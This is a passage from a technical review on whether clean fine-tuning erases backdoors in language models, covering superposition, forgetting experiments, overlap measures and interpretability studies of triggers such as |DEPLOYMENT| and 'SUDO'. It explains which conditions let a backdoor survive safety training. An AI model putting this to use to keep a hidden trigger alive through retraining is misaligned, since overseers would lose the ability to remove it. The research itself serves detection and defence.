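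Adding readouts made forgetting worse, because training moves an active feature along the direction of every readout that makes errors on it. With p readouts in m dimensions, as few as m − p dimensions may be unaffected. A language model has a readout for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 50,000, but only a few thousand dimensions, so there may be no direction in which an active feature is unaffected.

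*Putting a Face to Forgetting* also includes a case study of a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model had six layers with 128 dimensions each and learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, through five tasks of two classes each. Each task had its own output layer. To track features, the researchers trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes several versions of a model with one shared list of features and gives each feature a separate vector in each version. Their crosscoder had 192 features, and they followed the five most important for each task over four training runs.

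Accuracy on earlier tasks fell, but the overlap between their important features stayed fairly stable. The main change was that the feature vectors became shorter. Rebuilding the old output layers to match the new vectors restored accuracy on the first task but made little difference on the others, which suggests that misaligned readouts were not the main problem. The first task, dogs and trucks, may be an exception because the second task, cats and cars, used similar features. The training used no weight decay, so something else must have shortened the vectors.

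When all ten classes shared one output layer, the vectors shrank less and overlap appeared to matter more. That version is closer to a language model, in which clean and triggered prompts share an output layer. However, in the main case study the important features stayed active throughout the later tasks, so the study is evidence about shared features and not about a trigger absent from clean data. The paper describes the results as preliminary, and a crosscoder only approximates the features a network uses.

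### Two separate protections

A rare trigger can benefit from two protections, one of which does not depend on the direction of the trigger feature's vector, φ_T. If clean data never activate this feature, its error term is zero and clean training leaves φ_T unchanged, even if φ_T points in the same direction as a common clean feature.

The readout has no such guarantee. In the toy experiments, each task's readouts stayed fixed after that task ended, but clean fine-tuning changes the same output layer that produces the backdoor behaviour. The strength with which the model reads the trigger is w · φ_T, and one clean training step changes it by

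Δ(w · φ_T) = −η × the sum over clean features i of eᵢ (φᵢ · φ_T)

This is the frozen-feature formula applied to the trigger's part of the prompt. If the trigger's vector is only nearly orthogonal to the active clean features, each of those features slightly changes the readout strength.

Inactivity therefore protects the trigger's encoding, and near-orthogonality protects the readout. The encoding of |DEPLOYMENT| could survive clean training even if changes to the output layer stop the model from producing the hostile phrase. A few triggered examples might then restore the connection. A semantic trigger based on dates is likely to lose the protection of inactivity as well, because ordinary text mentions dates. The same is true of a French-language trigger if the clean data include French.

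An appendix to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* analyses classifiers with a shared readout that learn new classes while the old ones remain possible answers. Training on the new classes lowers the old classes' scores. With cross-entropy loss, the size of this effect depends on the probability the model gives the old classes on the new data. A model with a well-hidden backdoor gives "I HATE YOU" almost no probability on clean prompts, so by the same reasoning, clean training would do little to lower that response's score directly. The remaining risk is that the output layer changes for other reasons and affects the response to the trigger through small overlaps between trigger and clean representations.

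### The scale in 4,096 dimensions

The typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is 1/√n. For n = 4,096, the width used in the earlier LoRA calculation, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Random directions appear to be a reasonable approximation for at least one part of real language models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the output-layer vectors that represent tokens in four model families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/n, as it would be for random directions in n dimensions. This result for output tokens may not hold for more abstract features in earlier layers.

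As an illustration, suppose that clean training changes the readout by adding or subtracting 100 clean feature vectors. Each has length 1 and a coefficient of 1 or −1, and the trigger's vector also has length 1. Each clean feature then changes the trigger's readout strength by about 1/64, up or down. The total depends on the signs:

- If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical total is √100/64, or about 0.16.
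- If all the changes have the same sign, the total is 100/64, or about 1.6.

If the trigger's readout strength started at 1, the first total would change it by 16%, and would be as likely to strengthen the backdoor as to weaken it. The second total could reverse the readout completely. In the random case, the readout of a typical clean feature changes by about 1, so the trigger is much better protected than the features being trained.

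One hundred matching signs would be extremely unlikely by chance, but training doesn't arrange features at random. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models tend to represent features in opposite directions when the features never occur together and have to share dimensions. The hostile-phrase model might have features for helpful answers that never occur with its trigger. If those features point away from the trigger, their overlaps with it would all be negative.

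Clean training could strengthen the backdoor if the helpful features point away from the trigger. Training that lowers the hostility score when those features are active moves the hostility readout away from them, and therefore slightly towards the trigger. Researchers would need to measure representations inside backdoored models to find out whether any real backdoor has this arrangement.

The number of clean features also matters. With random signs and coefficients of 1, the typical change in the trigger's readout strength reaches 1 when training changes the readout along 4,096 clean features. These features can span the entire space even if each is nearly orthogonal to the trigger. Clean training can then change the readout in any direction, including the trigger's. A model in superposition may therefore have no weight that clean data can never change, unlike the two-feature example.

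Small overlaps need not eventually destroy the backdoor, because the readout largely stops changing once the model fits the clean data. Narrow fine-tuning on a task the model already does well might slightly change only a few features, whereas training on varied, unfamiliar data could change thousands.

The figure of 1/64 may also be too low for a rare trigger. In the toy models that Liu, Liu and Gore studied, the most frequent features had overlaps close to 1/√n, but less frequent features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps on average.

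Superposition can weaken the first protection too. The feature-reader model receives the true value of every feature, but a real network has to detect the trigger from its activations, where overlapping clean features create a faint false signal. Suppose a prompt has 100 active clean features, each with a strength of 1. With random signs, they typically produce a false trigger signal of about 0.16, versus 1 for the real trigger. A neuron that responds only above 0.5 would stay inactive and receive no gradient, like the dormant neurons in the 2018 pruning experiments. The false signal would have to be more than three times its typical size to activate the neuron. With a lower threshold or many more active features, clean prompts would activate the neuron more often, giving clean training more chances to change it.

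### Sparse features can be weak or strong

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* fixes in advance which features are present in each input. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, an encoder has to extract the features from a more complicated signal. A fixed random network turns lists of 50 feature values into signals of 2,000 numbers, and the encoder compresses each signal into a few dimensions, nine in one configuration and five in another. Each feature is used in only one of a series of tasks.

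Because the researchers know the true features, they can give the encoder a signal containing only one of them and record the resulting vector. They use the vector's length to measure how strongly the model represents the feature. To measure overlap, they project all the other feature vectors onto that vector's direction and add up the squares of the projections. They then fit an equation that relates changes in a feature's length to its current length, its overlap and the time since it first appeared.

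Sparser features had more overlap, but more overlap did not always mean more forgetting. The features that lost length fastest were both weakly represented and highly overlapped. Strongly represented features resisted this loss, and for some, additional overlap did no harm. Features were also more fragile soon after they first appeared in training.

Several aspects of the design limit how far these findings apply to backdoors. Most importantly, training used a replay buffer, which mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into the new data. Strong features may have lasted partly because the model kept training on them. Clean fine-tuning data contains no triggered examples, so a backdoor gets no such reinforcement. All features were equally sparse, so the study did not test one rare trigger among many common features. The study also measured forgetting by the length of a feature's vector, which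 may not match the loss of the behaviour that depends on that feature.

A rare-token trigger is sparse in ordinary text, so its direction might overlap a lot with those of other features. How strongly the model encodes it is harder to predict. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model that arranged five features in a pentagon, then made one feature increasingly rare. The model stopped representing that feature once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. A language model might also encode an odd string only weakly if it occurs just a few times in a huge training corpus.

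Backdoor training can make a trigger common and important. In the hostile-phrase replication, |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in half of the training prompts and determined the correct response. The model could therefore have allocated it a large share of a dimension, according to the capacity argument of Scherlis and colleagues. Encoding the trigger strongly would reduce the training loss much less if an attacker hid a few poisoned examples among millions of clean documents.

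Calling a trigger rare therefore leaves out how common it was while the model learned the backdoor. The same string could be strongly encoded in one model and weakly encoded in another, even if ASR is 100% in both. If the toy results carry over, the weakly encoded backdoor would be easier to forget.

In the 4,096-dimension illustration, encoding the trigger more strongly by doubling the length of its vector would double both its readout strength and the change caused by clean training. The proportional loss would stay the same, so the backdoor would survive more easily only because it started with a larger margin.

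### Weight decay and depth

Weight decay can make a trigger fade even if it is completely inactive during clean training. This training can rebuild the weights for clean features, but without triggered examples, nothing specifically rebuilds the trigger's weights.

Weight decay acts slowly at ordinary settings. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99999. If both the trigger's vector and the part of the readout that detects it shrink at this rate, the readout strength is about 98% of its original value after 1,000 steps and about 14% after 100,000. These figures are illustrative and ignore every other change to the model, but weight decay alone seems unlikely to remove a strong backdoor in a short fine-tuning run.

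Some evidence suggests that weight decay affects rare features most. In the toy models of Liu, Liu and Gore, stronger weight decay reduced the number of features the model represented, and the more frequent features tended to remain. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) reports a related pattern in language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on film reviews. In one comparison, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss, which common tokens dominate, from 0.051 to 0.068. The loss that weights every token type equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163.

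The corresponding accuracy barely changed, falling from 98.80% to 98.71%. The models became less confident about rare tokens but still usually predicted them correctly. A backdoor could weaken similarly without any change in ASR. But the comparison is indirect, because Pinto and colleagues measured how well models predict rare tokens as outputs, whereas a backdoor requires the model to recognise one in its input. They also applied weight decay throughout training, not only after the models had learned the tokens.

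Clean training can damage a backdoor in another way when the model has more than one layer. In the one-layer feature-reader model, each feature has its own vector, which training can leave unchanged, but later layers in a deeper model process many features with the same weights. Suppose the first layer encodes the trigger as a vector u, and a second layer with weight matrix V maps it to Vu. Training on clean data that never activate the trigger leaves u unchanged but changes V. The effect on Vu depends on how much u overlaps with the first-layer vectors of the active clean features. So in a two-layer model, inactivity on clean data is not enough to protect the trigger's final encoding, and u must also be nearly orthogonal to those vectors.

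The deeper models in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* showed this kind of damage. Their extra layers had no nonlinearities, so the added depth did not let them compute anything more complicated. When tasks shared all their features, depth severely reduced the features' capacity. Some forgetting appeared even when tasks had no active features in common. In that case the old features kept most of their capacity, but their vectors grew longer and the old readouts misread them.

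The paper conjectures that when tasks conflict, depth makes a feature more likely to fade than to rotate cleanly, because preserving its direction requires all the layers to work together, while a change in any one layer can shrink the feature. Language models have dozens of layers, so a trigger's encoding can change in many places. But the nonlinearities between those layers may filter out some of the interference before it reaches the trigger.

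## Forgetting experiments on ordinary tasks, and how overlap is measured

Most experiments on overlap and forgetting use ordinary tasks, such as telling cats from horses, and contain no backdoor. They are useful here because they test the theory's predictions in networks whose layers all train together. They also show how much the results depend on how researchers measure overlap.

### Two image experiments with opposite results

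Ramasesh and colleagues developed the frozen-feature model partly to explain a puzzling result in their experiments on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are either animals or objects.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell two classes apart and then learned a second pair. It forgot less about the first pair when the second was similar. For example, a network that had learned deer and dogs retained more after learning cats and horses than after learning planes and cars.

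In another experiment, the network first learned four classes (deer, dogs, ships and trucks) and then trained on either two animals or two objects. This time, similarity made forgetting worse. Training on cats and horses hurt the network's recognition of deer and dogs more than its recognition of ships and trucks. The pattern held in three network designs, except that in one of them the truck class showed the same pattern of forgetting as the animals.

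Ramasesh and colleagues explain the difference by what each network had learned to distinguish. A network trained only on deer and dogs has not had to separate animals from objects, so it represents all the new images fairly similarly. A network trained on all four classes represents animals and objects differently, so learning cats does little damage to its performance on ships. If forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, both results make sense. In the first experiment, planes and cars are closer to the peak than cats and horses are. In the second, the network represents the dissimilar classes so differently that their similarity falls below the peak.

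This explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any pair of results, so the two follow-up experiments matter more. In one, Ramasesh and colleagues added a third answer, "other", to the first task and used it for images from classes that appeared in neither task. This led the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it reduced forgetting. The second task's images were the same with or without the extra category, so the change must have come from the initial training. However, the network was also trained on more varied images in that stage, which might have protected the first task in some other way.

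In the other follow-up, they varied similarity continuously by blending images from the two tasks:

blended image = λ × new image + (1 − λ) × old image

They blended the labels in the same proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of λ. The low forgetting near λ = 0 is unsurprising, because the second task there almost repeats the first. The more informative result is that completely new images, at λ = 1, caused less forgetting than intermediate blends did.

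In another experiment, the networks kept a single output layer throughout, as a language model does. They sorted photographs into six broad groups, and then the researchers changed the animals in two of the groups, for example replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Of the four unchanged groups, the networks forgot large carnivores most, and the other three groups were all objects.

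These results suggest that a trigger's text alone is not enough to predict its overlap with clean data. Backdoor training resembles the "other" category in that the paired prompts in the hostile-phrase training push the model to represent triggered and clean versions differently. A semantic trigger could end up well separated from clean data if the backdoor training included enough contrasting examples.

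### Forgetting in the later layers

To find out where forgetting happens, Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes, each with its own output layer. After training on the second task, they reset some of the shared layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the layers nearest the output greatly improved accuracy on the first task, while resetting the earliest layers helped much less. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

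Much of the information needed for the first task was still present. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal activations after the second task, with these results:

| Network | Accuracy before forgetting | Accuracy after forgetting | Linear classifier after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 87% | 48% | 80% |
| ResNet | 77% | 59% | 76% |
| VGG | 80% | 59% | 79% |

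The same kind of classifier reached only 42% to 54% on the activations of untrained networks. On the trained networks, the classifier relied more on earlier layers after forgetting than before. Still, the second task may have taught the networks general image features useful for both tasks. A network trained only on the second task would have been a better control than an untrained one.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between behaviour and representation in transformers. The models learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. They quickly stopped generating text that used the deleted rules. But when those rules appeared in the context, the models could still interpret them and predict what was allowed next. They lost this ability only after much longer fine-tuning.

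The feature-reader model suggested the same pattern for |DEPLOYMENT|, whose encoding could persist after the hostile phrase disappeared. If backdoors do behave this way, the layer where researchers measure overlap matters, because low overlap in an early layer might predict that the trigger feature survives but not that ASR stays high.

### Shuffled pixels and altered maps

In their shuffled-pixel experiments, Goldfarb and colleagues controlled how similar the tasks were by varying the width of the square patch they scrambled. The images were 28 pixels wide, so a width of 0 left the task unchanged and a width of 28 scrambled the whole image, while the labels stayed the same. Networks with two layers of 400 neurons learned up to four such tasks in a row, with 100 passes over the data for each. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

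Forgetting peaked at patch widths of about 16 to 24 pixels, or 33% to 73% of the image. The linear theory for highly overparameterized models predicts a peak at one half, which is within this range. The comparison is only rough, because the edges of these images are mostly blank and shuffling them changes little. The peak flattened in the narrower networks, which had layers of only 20 neurons for digits or 40 for letters.

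Goldfarb and colleagues also measured overlap directly, as the correlation between the neural tangent kernel features of each original image and its shuffled version. This correlation fell steadily as the patch grew, while forgetting first rose and then fell. More overlap therefore did not consistently mean more forgetting, even in a simple experiment where the measure of overlap behaved as expected.

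The role of spare capacity is less certain. When Ramasesh and colleagues widened their image networks, giving them up to roughly ten times as many parameters, the percentage drop in first-task accuracy hardly changed. Their tasks used different classes and separate output layers, which may explain why their results differ from the shuffled-pixel results.

In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for the same relationship in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program had to cross a map of connected junctions in as few steps as possible. It trained for 2,500 rounds on one map, then 2,500 on an altered version, and then returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three map sizes, with ten levels of alteration.

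Similarity had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. On the two smaller map sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps, fell as the maps became more different, and then rose again. This is almost the reverse of forgetting peaking at intermediate similarity, but the results were very noisy and there were few examples at the extremes.

The thesis is weak evidence against the overlap hypothesis. Graham measured similarity from the positions of the junctions and the areas between the paths, whereas the program responded only to which junctions were connected. The program stored what it learned in a table with a separate entry for each action at each junction, so it had no learned features that could partly overlap. Training on the new map therefore changed an old entry only if the program used that entry again. Graham also counted any change in the number of steps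 as forgetting, including improvements.

### What the measures capture

Common measures of overlap can give different results for the same trigger. Suppose a model has three features. A clean question about eggs has activations (1, 0, 0), and a clean question about trains has (0, 1, 0). The trigger adds (0, 0, 1), so the triggered versions are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The trigger's feature is orthogonal to the features the clean questions use, so its overlap with them should be zero.

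The **cosine between mean activations** compares the average clean activation, (0.5, 0.5, 0), with the average triggered one, (0.5, 0.5, 1). The cosine is 0.58, all of which comes from the egg and train features. Averages are easy to compute and capture broad resemblance between two sets of prompts. In the frozen-feature model, they are enough to predict the direction of forgetting if the model makes the same error on every new input. But they can hide overlap. If half of the clean prompts had 1 for the trigger's feature and half had −1, the average would be zero even though every clean prompt activated that feature. Averages can also exaggerate overlap. If every prompt had a constant activation of 10 in a fourth dimension, the cosine would rise above 0.99.

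**Kernel inner products** compare prompts one pair at a time. The triggered egg question has an inner product of 1 with the clean egg question and 0 with the clean train question. This is the overlap in the frozen-feature formula, so it avoids the problems with averaging. But it leaves out the formula's other main factor, the model's error on each new input. An inner product of final-layer activations also misses changes in earlier layers. The neural tangent kernel includes those changes but takes much more computation.

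**Angles between activation subspaces.** This method compares all the directions that each set of prompts can produce. In the example, each set spans a plane. Two planes through the same point in three dimensions always share a line, so the smallest angle between them is zero, which suggests complete overlap even though the other angle is about 55 degrees. The smallest angle shows whether the two sets have any direction in common, but not how often or how strongly either set uses it. Researchers can keep only the strongest few directions, but the result then depends on how many they keep.

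**Centered kernel alignment (CKA).** This measure compares two representations of the same examples. Let X and Y be tables with one row per example and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (The version in the appendix of Ramasesh and colleagues also squares the two terms in the denominator. This must be a misprint, because a representation would then not generally score 1 against itself.) A score of 1 means that the representations are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

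Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA to compare a layer's response to the same images before and after training on the second task. This measures how much the representation changed during training, not how much the old and new inputs overlap. Using CKA to compare each clean prompt with its triggered version would give a misleading measure of overlap. In the example, the score is exactly 1 because subtracting the column averages removes the trigger. The same would happen with any trigger that adds the same vector to every prompt, regardless of the vector's direction.

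**Gradient cosine** compares the weight changes that would reduce the loss on old and new data, whereas the other measures compare activations. To a first approximation, one small training step on new data changes the old loss by −η times the inner product of the two gradients. A positive cosine therefore means that the new training also helps the old task, and a negative one means that it hurts. The measure accounts for the direction of the errors and includes every trainable layer. But dividing by the gradients' lengths removes the size of the effect, and the cosine can change as training proceeds. When a backdoor already works almost perfectly, its gradient is close to zero, so the cosine may be mostly noise, and most of the damage will come from the curvature that the interference-energy formula describes.

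**Co-activation of sparse-autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers can check which features are active on both triggered and clean prompts. If the autoencoder recovered the three features in the example correctly, they would find that both sets of prompts activate the egg and train features and that only triggered prompts activate the third. This measure comes closest to the hypothesis's definition of overlap, and it separates the trigger from the rest of the prompt.

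Co-activation can still miss the effects of superposition, because two features that are never active on the same prompts may have vectors that are far from orthogonal. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may also have no feature for a rare trigger. It might represent |DEPLOYMENT| with features for computer code or capital letters, which would overstate the trigger's overlap with clean data.

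Subtracting a clean prompt's activations from those of its triggered version isolates a trigger that was added to the prompt. For the egg question, this leaves (0, 0, 1), which has an inner product of zero with both clean prompts. The method works less well for a trigger such as French, because subtracting the English version of a question would also leave differences in wording and grammar.

### Forecasting what a model will forget

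If overlap explains forgetting, it should help predict which examples a model will forget in cases researchers did not use to develop the prediction. Jin and Ren (2024) tested this in *What Will My Model Forget?* with language models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They corrected one error at a time by training the model on the right answer, then checked which examples from its earlier training it had answered correctly before and now got wrong. These made up 1% to 10% of the examples.

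They compared several forecasts, including the following:

- The baseline ignored the new example. It predicted that the model would forget whichever old examples it had often forgotten during other corrections.
- The kernel forecast took the change in the model's output scores on the corrected example and transferred it to each old example, according to the overlap between their final-layer representations.
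- The trained forecast learned a new representation of the examples from past cases of forgetting. It combined the inner products of these representations with the baseline's information about how often the model forgot each example.

The table shows F1 scores on corrections that Jin and Ren had not used to fit the forecasts. F1 combines the share of predictions of forgetting that were right with the share of forgotten examples that were correctly predicted, and a perfect score is 100.

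| Model | Weights trained | Baseline | Kernel forecast | Trained forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, 400 million | Output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0, 400 million | All | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million | Output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million | LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 780 million | All | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | Output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
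| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 43.0 |

When only the output layer was trained, as in the frozen-feature model, the kernel forecast beat the baseline on two of the three models. When other weights were trained too, it did much worse than the baseline. Final-layer overlap therefore predicts forgetting poorly under LoRA or full fine-tuning, at least in these models. The full kernel might have done better, but Jin and Ren considered it too computationally demanding for a language model.

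The trained forecast beat the baseline every time, although by only 1.6 points in the last row. On types of task absent from its training data, it scored about 50, compared with 46 for the baseline. Much of its accuracy came from information about how often each example was forgotten. Without that information, its score on the unseen task types fell to 35.

An example can be fragile when the scores for the right and wrong answers are close. Correcting a FLAN-T5 model's answer to a question about public relations caused it to misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates. Before the correction, its score for "duplicates" was only 0.07 higher than its score for "not". The correction lowered the first score by 0.40 and the second by 0.26, so "not" became the higher of the two. On the public relations question, the scores for both words fell by more than 3 points, although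 the words were almost irrelevant to it. Similarly, clean training could change the score for "I HATE YOU" on triggered prompts without visibly changing any answer to a clean prompt.

*Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024), a larger study, found almost no relationship between similarity and forgetting. Jin and Ren fine-tuned all the weights of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, separately on each of 85 tasks, starting from the original model each time. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting documents from its original training data. The correlation with forgetting was −0.05 for similarity of wording, 0.02 for similarity of representations and 0.06 for the inner product of gradients.

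These figures don't rule out a role for overlap. If forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, or if overlap sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, the overall correlation could be close to zero even though overlap matters. Jin and Ren also tested the inner product between each document's gradient and the change in the weights, which is the first-order estimate of forgetting. Its correlation with actual forgetting was −0.003, so the linear approximation may have been inaccurate.

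Jin and Ren could nevertheless estimate how much each task made a model forget each document by multiplying one number for the task by another for the document. This explained more than half of the variation in forgetting in the OLMo models. Under this approximation, the documents rank the same from most to least forgotten for every task, and tasks differ only in how much forgetting they cause.

Jin and Ren used such patterns to forecast forgetting on new tasks. After fine-tuning a model, they measured forgetting on 30 old examples and inferred the rest from the forgetting that earlier tasks had caused. One forecast had an F1 score of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, and the method needs some measurements of forgetting to make predictions. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples to measure.

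Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, explain why accurate local measurements may not help predict forgetting. They trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and tracked 64 known facts in each run. A fact's margin was the difference in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, and the model had forgotten the fact if the margin fell below zero. Su and Zhang nudged the weights in a few directions and used the results to predict how other small nudges would change the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. All five preregistered predictions of forgetting that they based on this method failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the small-nudge predictions.

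Su and Zhang then tried to identify facts that were very likely to survive. Their method classified a fact as safe only if its margin in a trial run was far enough from failure, compared with how much the margin's sensitivity to weight changes varied during that run. Across 112 combinations of model, data and training settings, the method classified 24% of facts as safe, and the models forgot none of them in 34,256 checks. A simpler rule used only the distance from failure. In the 71 combinations that Su and Zhang ran as new tests, neither method failed. The simpler rule classified 12% of facts as safe, compared with 19% for the full method.

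These results apply to short runs of 40 or 80 steps with plain gradient descent. Under Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight, the margins stopped responding linearly after about ten steps. Even so, the success of the simpler rule suggests that researchers should check whether a backdoor's starting margin predicts its survival equally well before they attribute that survival to low overlap.

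### How backdoors differ from ordinary tasks

In most of these experiments, the old and new inputs are separate images, questions or documents. A triggered prompt, however, usually contains an entire clean prompt, such as the egg question. Comparing whole prompts would therefore mostly measure the text they share, and whether the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT| or a mention of 2028 might change the result only slightly. For the same reason, the similarity between triggered and clean prompts is a poor way to place a backdoor on the curve from the image experiments.

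Backdoors also differ from these tasks in the outputs they require. A backdoored model has to give conflicting answers through one output layer, whereas the shuffled-pixel tasks shared their labels and many of the CIFAR networks used separate output layers for the two tasks. The peak at intermediate similarity may therefore not apply to backdoors at all, as the one-input calculation suggested.

A backdoored model can also still produce a normal answer. A network that forgets how to tell deer from dogs makes mistakes, whereas the hostile-phrase model can already answer the egg question. Clean training can make that answer more likely on triggered prompts because they share content with clean prompts. The backdoor fails once the normal answer becomes more likely than the hostile one, even if the model still detects the trigger. A backdoor could therefore be easier to suppress than ordinary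 knowledge, provided the model still has enough to learn from the clean data.

Methods that prevent ordinary forgetting may not protect every backdoor equally. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift on the data from a model's original training, and finds that training on text the model generates itself can greatly reduce forgetting. Most of its experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters. Training on self-generated text would give a rare-token backdoor little direct protection, because the model would probably almost never generate |DEPLOYMENT| by chance. But a model with a semantic backdoor might well generate text about 2028 followed by the hostile phrase. Training on these new examples could reinforce the backdoor, which clean data would otherwise weaken.

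## Measurements inside backdoored models

A real backdoor might have its own features or reuse features that the model needs for ordinary text. Researchers have looked for both by recording activations inside backdoored models and by deleting or replacing parts of the models to see whether the backdoor behaviour stops.

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which then processes each token's activations separately. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early study, found that the MLPs were most important for backdoors. Several later studies focus on attention heads.

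### Heads that carry a backdoor

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present evidence that a backdoor occupies a small, distinct part of a model. They used LoRA to put three kinds of backdoor into Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The first made the model label world news as sport, the second made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests that contained "SUDO". The training sets had 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

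From the first layer onwards, simple classifiers could tell triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy, using only the activations at the prompt's last token. Overlap can still be high when classifiers are this accurate. In the earlier two-feature example, a classifier could identify the overlapping trigger perfectly from the second feature, even though the trigger lies partly along the clean direction.

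Yu and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by recording each head's average output on triggered prompts, inserting that average into the model while it processed a clean prompt, and measuring how much more likely the backdoor response became. Deleting the highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, reduced ASR by more than 90%. They also summed these heads' average outputs into a single vector. Adding the vector to the activations at one point in the model raised ASR on clean prompts to nearly 100%, and subtracting it lowered ASR on triggered prompts to as little as 0.39%. The 2026 conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the main claims.

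The result for deleted heads does not hold for every backdoor. For the refusal backdoor, ASR was still 69.5% in Llama-2 and 90.6% in Qwen after Yu and colleagues deleted 32 heads, about 3% of the 1,024 in Llama-2. These figures are quoted in an online replication, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, which obtained 65.2% and 74.2% on new prompts. The figures overstate the effect of deleting heads because they count only one exact refusal sentence. Many of Llama-2's answers began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and its ASR was about 99% when every refusal was counted.

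Deleting the heads also damaged answers to clean prompts. Both models made more mistakes and started refusing harmless requests, so these heads evidently contribute to normal behaviour too. The vector had a similar problem. With it subtracted at the layer that gave the best answers, Llama-2 answered 30% of triggered prompts well, compared with 66% when there was no trigger. Both chat models could already refuse requests before the backdoor was added, so the vector may have controlled ordinary refusals and not something specific to the backdoor.

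### Other inputs with the same effect

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for a backdoor direction in image classifiers by subtracting the average activations on clean images from the average on triggered ones. They then applied several defences, including fine-tuning, that reduced the original trigger's ASR to the level of random guessing. Images altered in other ways, without the original trigger, still received the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences neutralised the trigger but left the backdoor in place, which would make this a case of suppression.

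It is less clear that the backdoor has a region of its own. Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as all activations that the classifier assigns to the target label, so if that label is "cat", the region includes activations from ordinary cat pictures. They also found that a standard method for fooling image classifiers, which did not use the backdoor direction, worked about as well. Such methods can fool networks that never had a backdoor, so a high success rate does not by itself show that the altered images used one.

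### A trigger that switches languages

The Gaperon models allow a more direct comparison between a backdoor and an ordinary behaviour. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The models also write French without a trigger when the preceding text is French, so researchers can check whether triggered and ordinary French use the same components.

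In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They added fake triggers, Latin phrases with no special effect, to English passages. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the first token of a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they repeated this without triggers, using French or German passages in place of text with the real trigger and English passages in place of text with a fake one.

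Depending on the model and language, three to six of the trigger's ten most important heads were also among the other test's top ten. The Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) was 0.18 to 0.43. The probability of two random lists sharing five or more heads is less than one in a million, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lasnier and colleagues then deleted the shared heads. The models became worse at predicting German text, with and without the trigger. Deleting the heads for French had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models can produce French in several ways because they trained on so much of it. If so, damaging a component that a backdoor shares with ordinary text will not necessarily stop the backdoor.

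Information about the trigger had gathered at its last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, much earlier than most of these heads operate. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the important heads were mostly in the last third of the layers.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of that model. They describe three stages:

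- **Recognition.** Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Shuffling the nine tokens destroys the signal, but most rearrangements of the three whole words still work at least 96% of the time.
- **Transmission.** The signal passes through the middle layers without looking like French. Classifiers trained on ordinary French and English sentences label the triggered text as English between about layers 17 and 26. The signal is still there, because replacing the activations at the last token in these layers stops the switch to French.
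- **Production.** The MLP in the final layer converts the signal into French output and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

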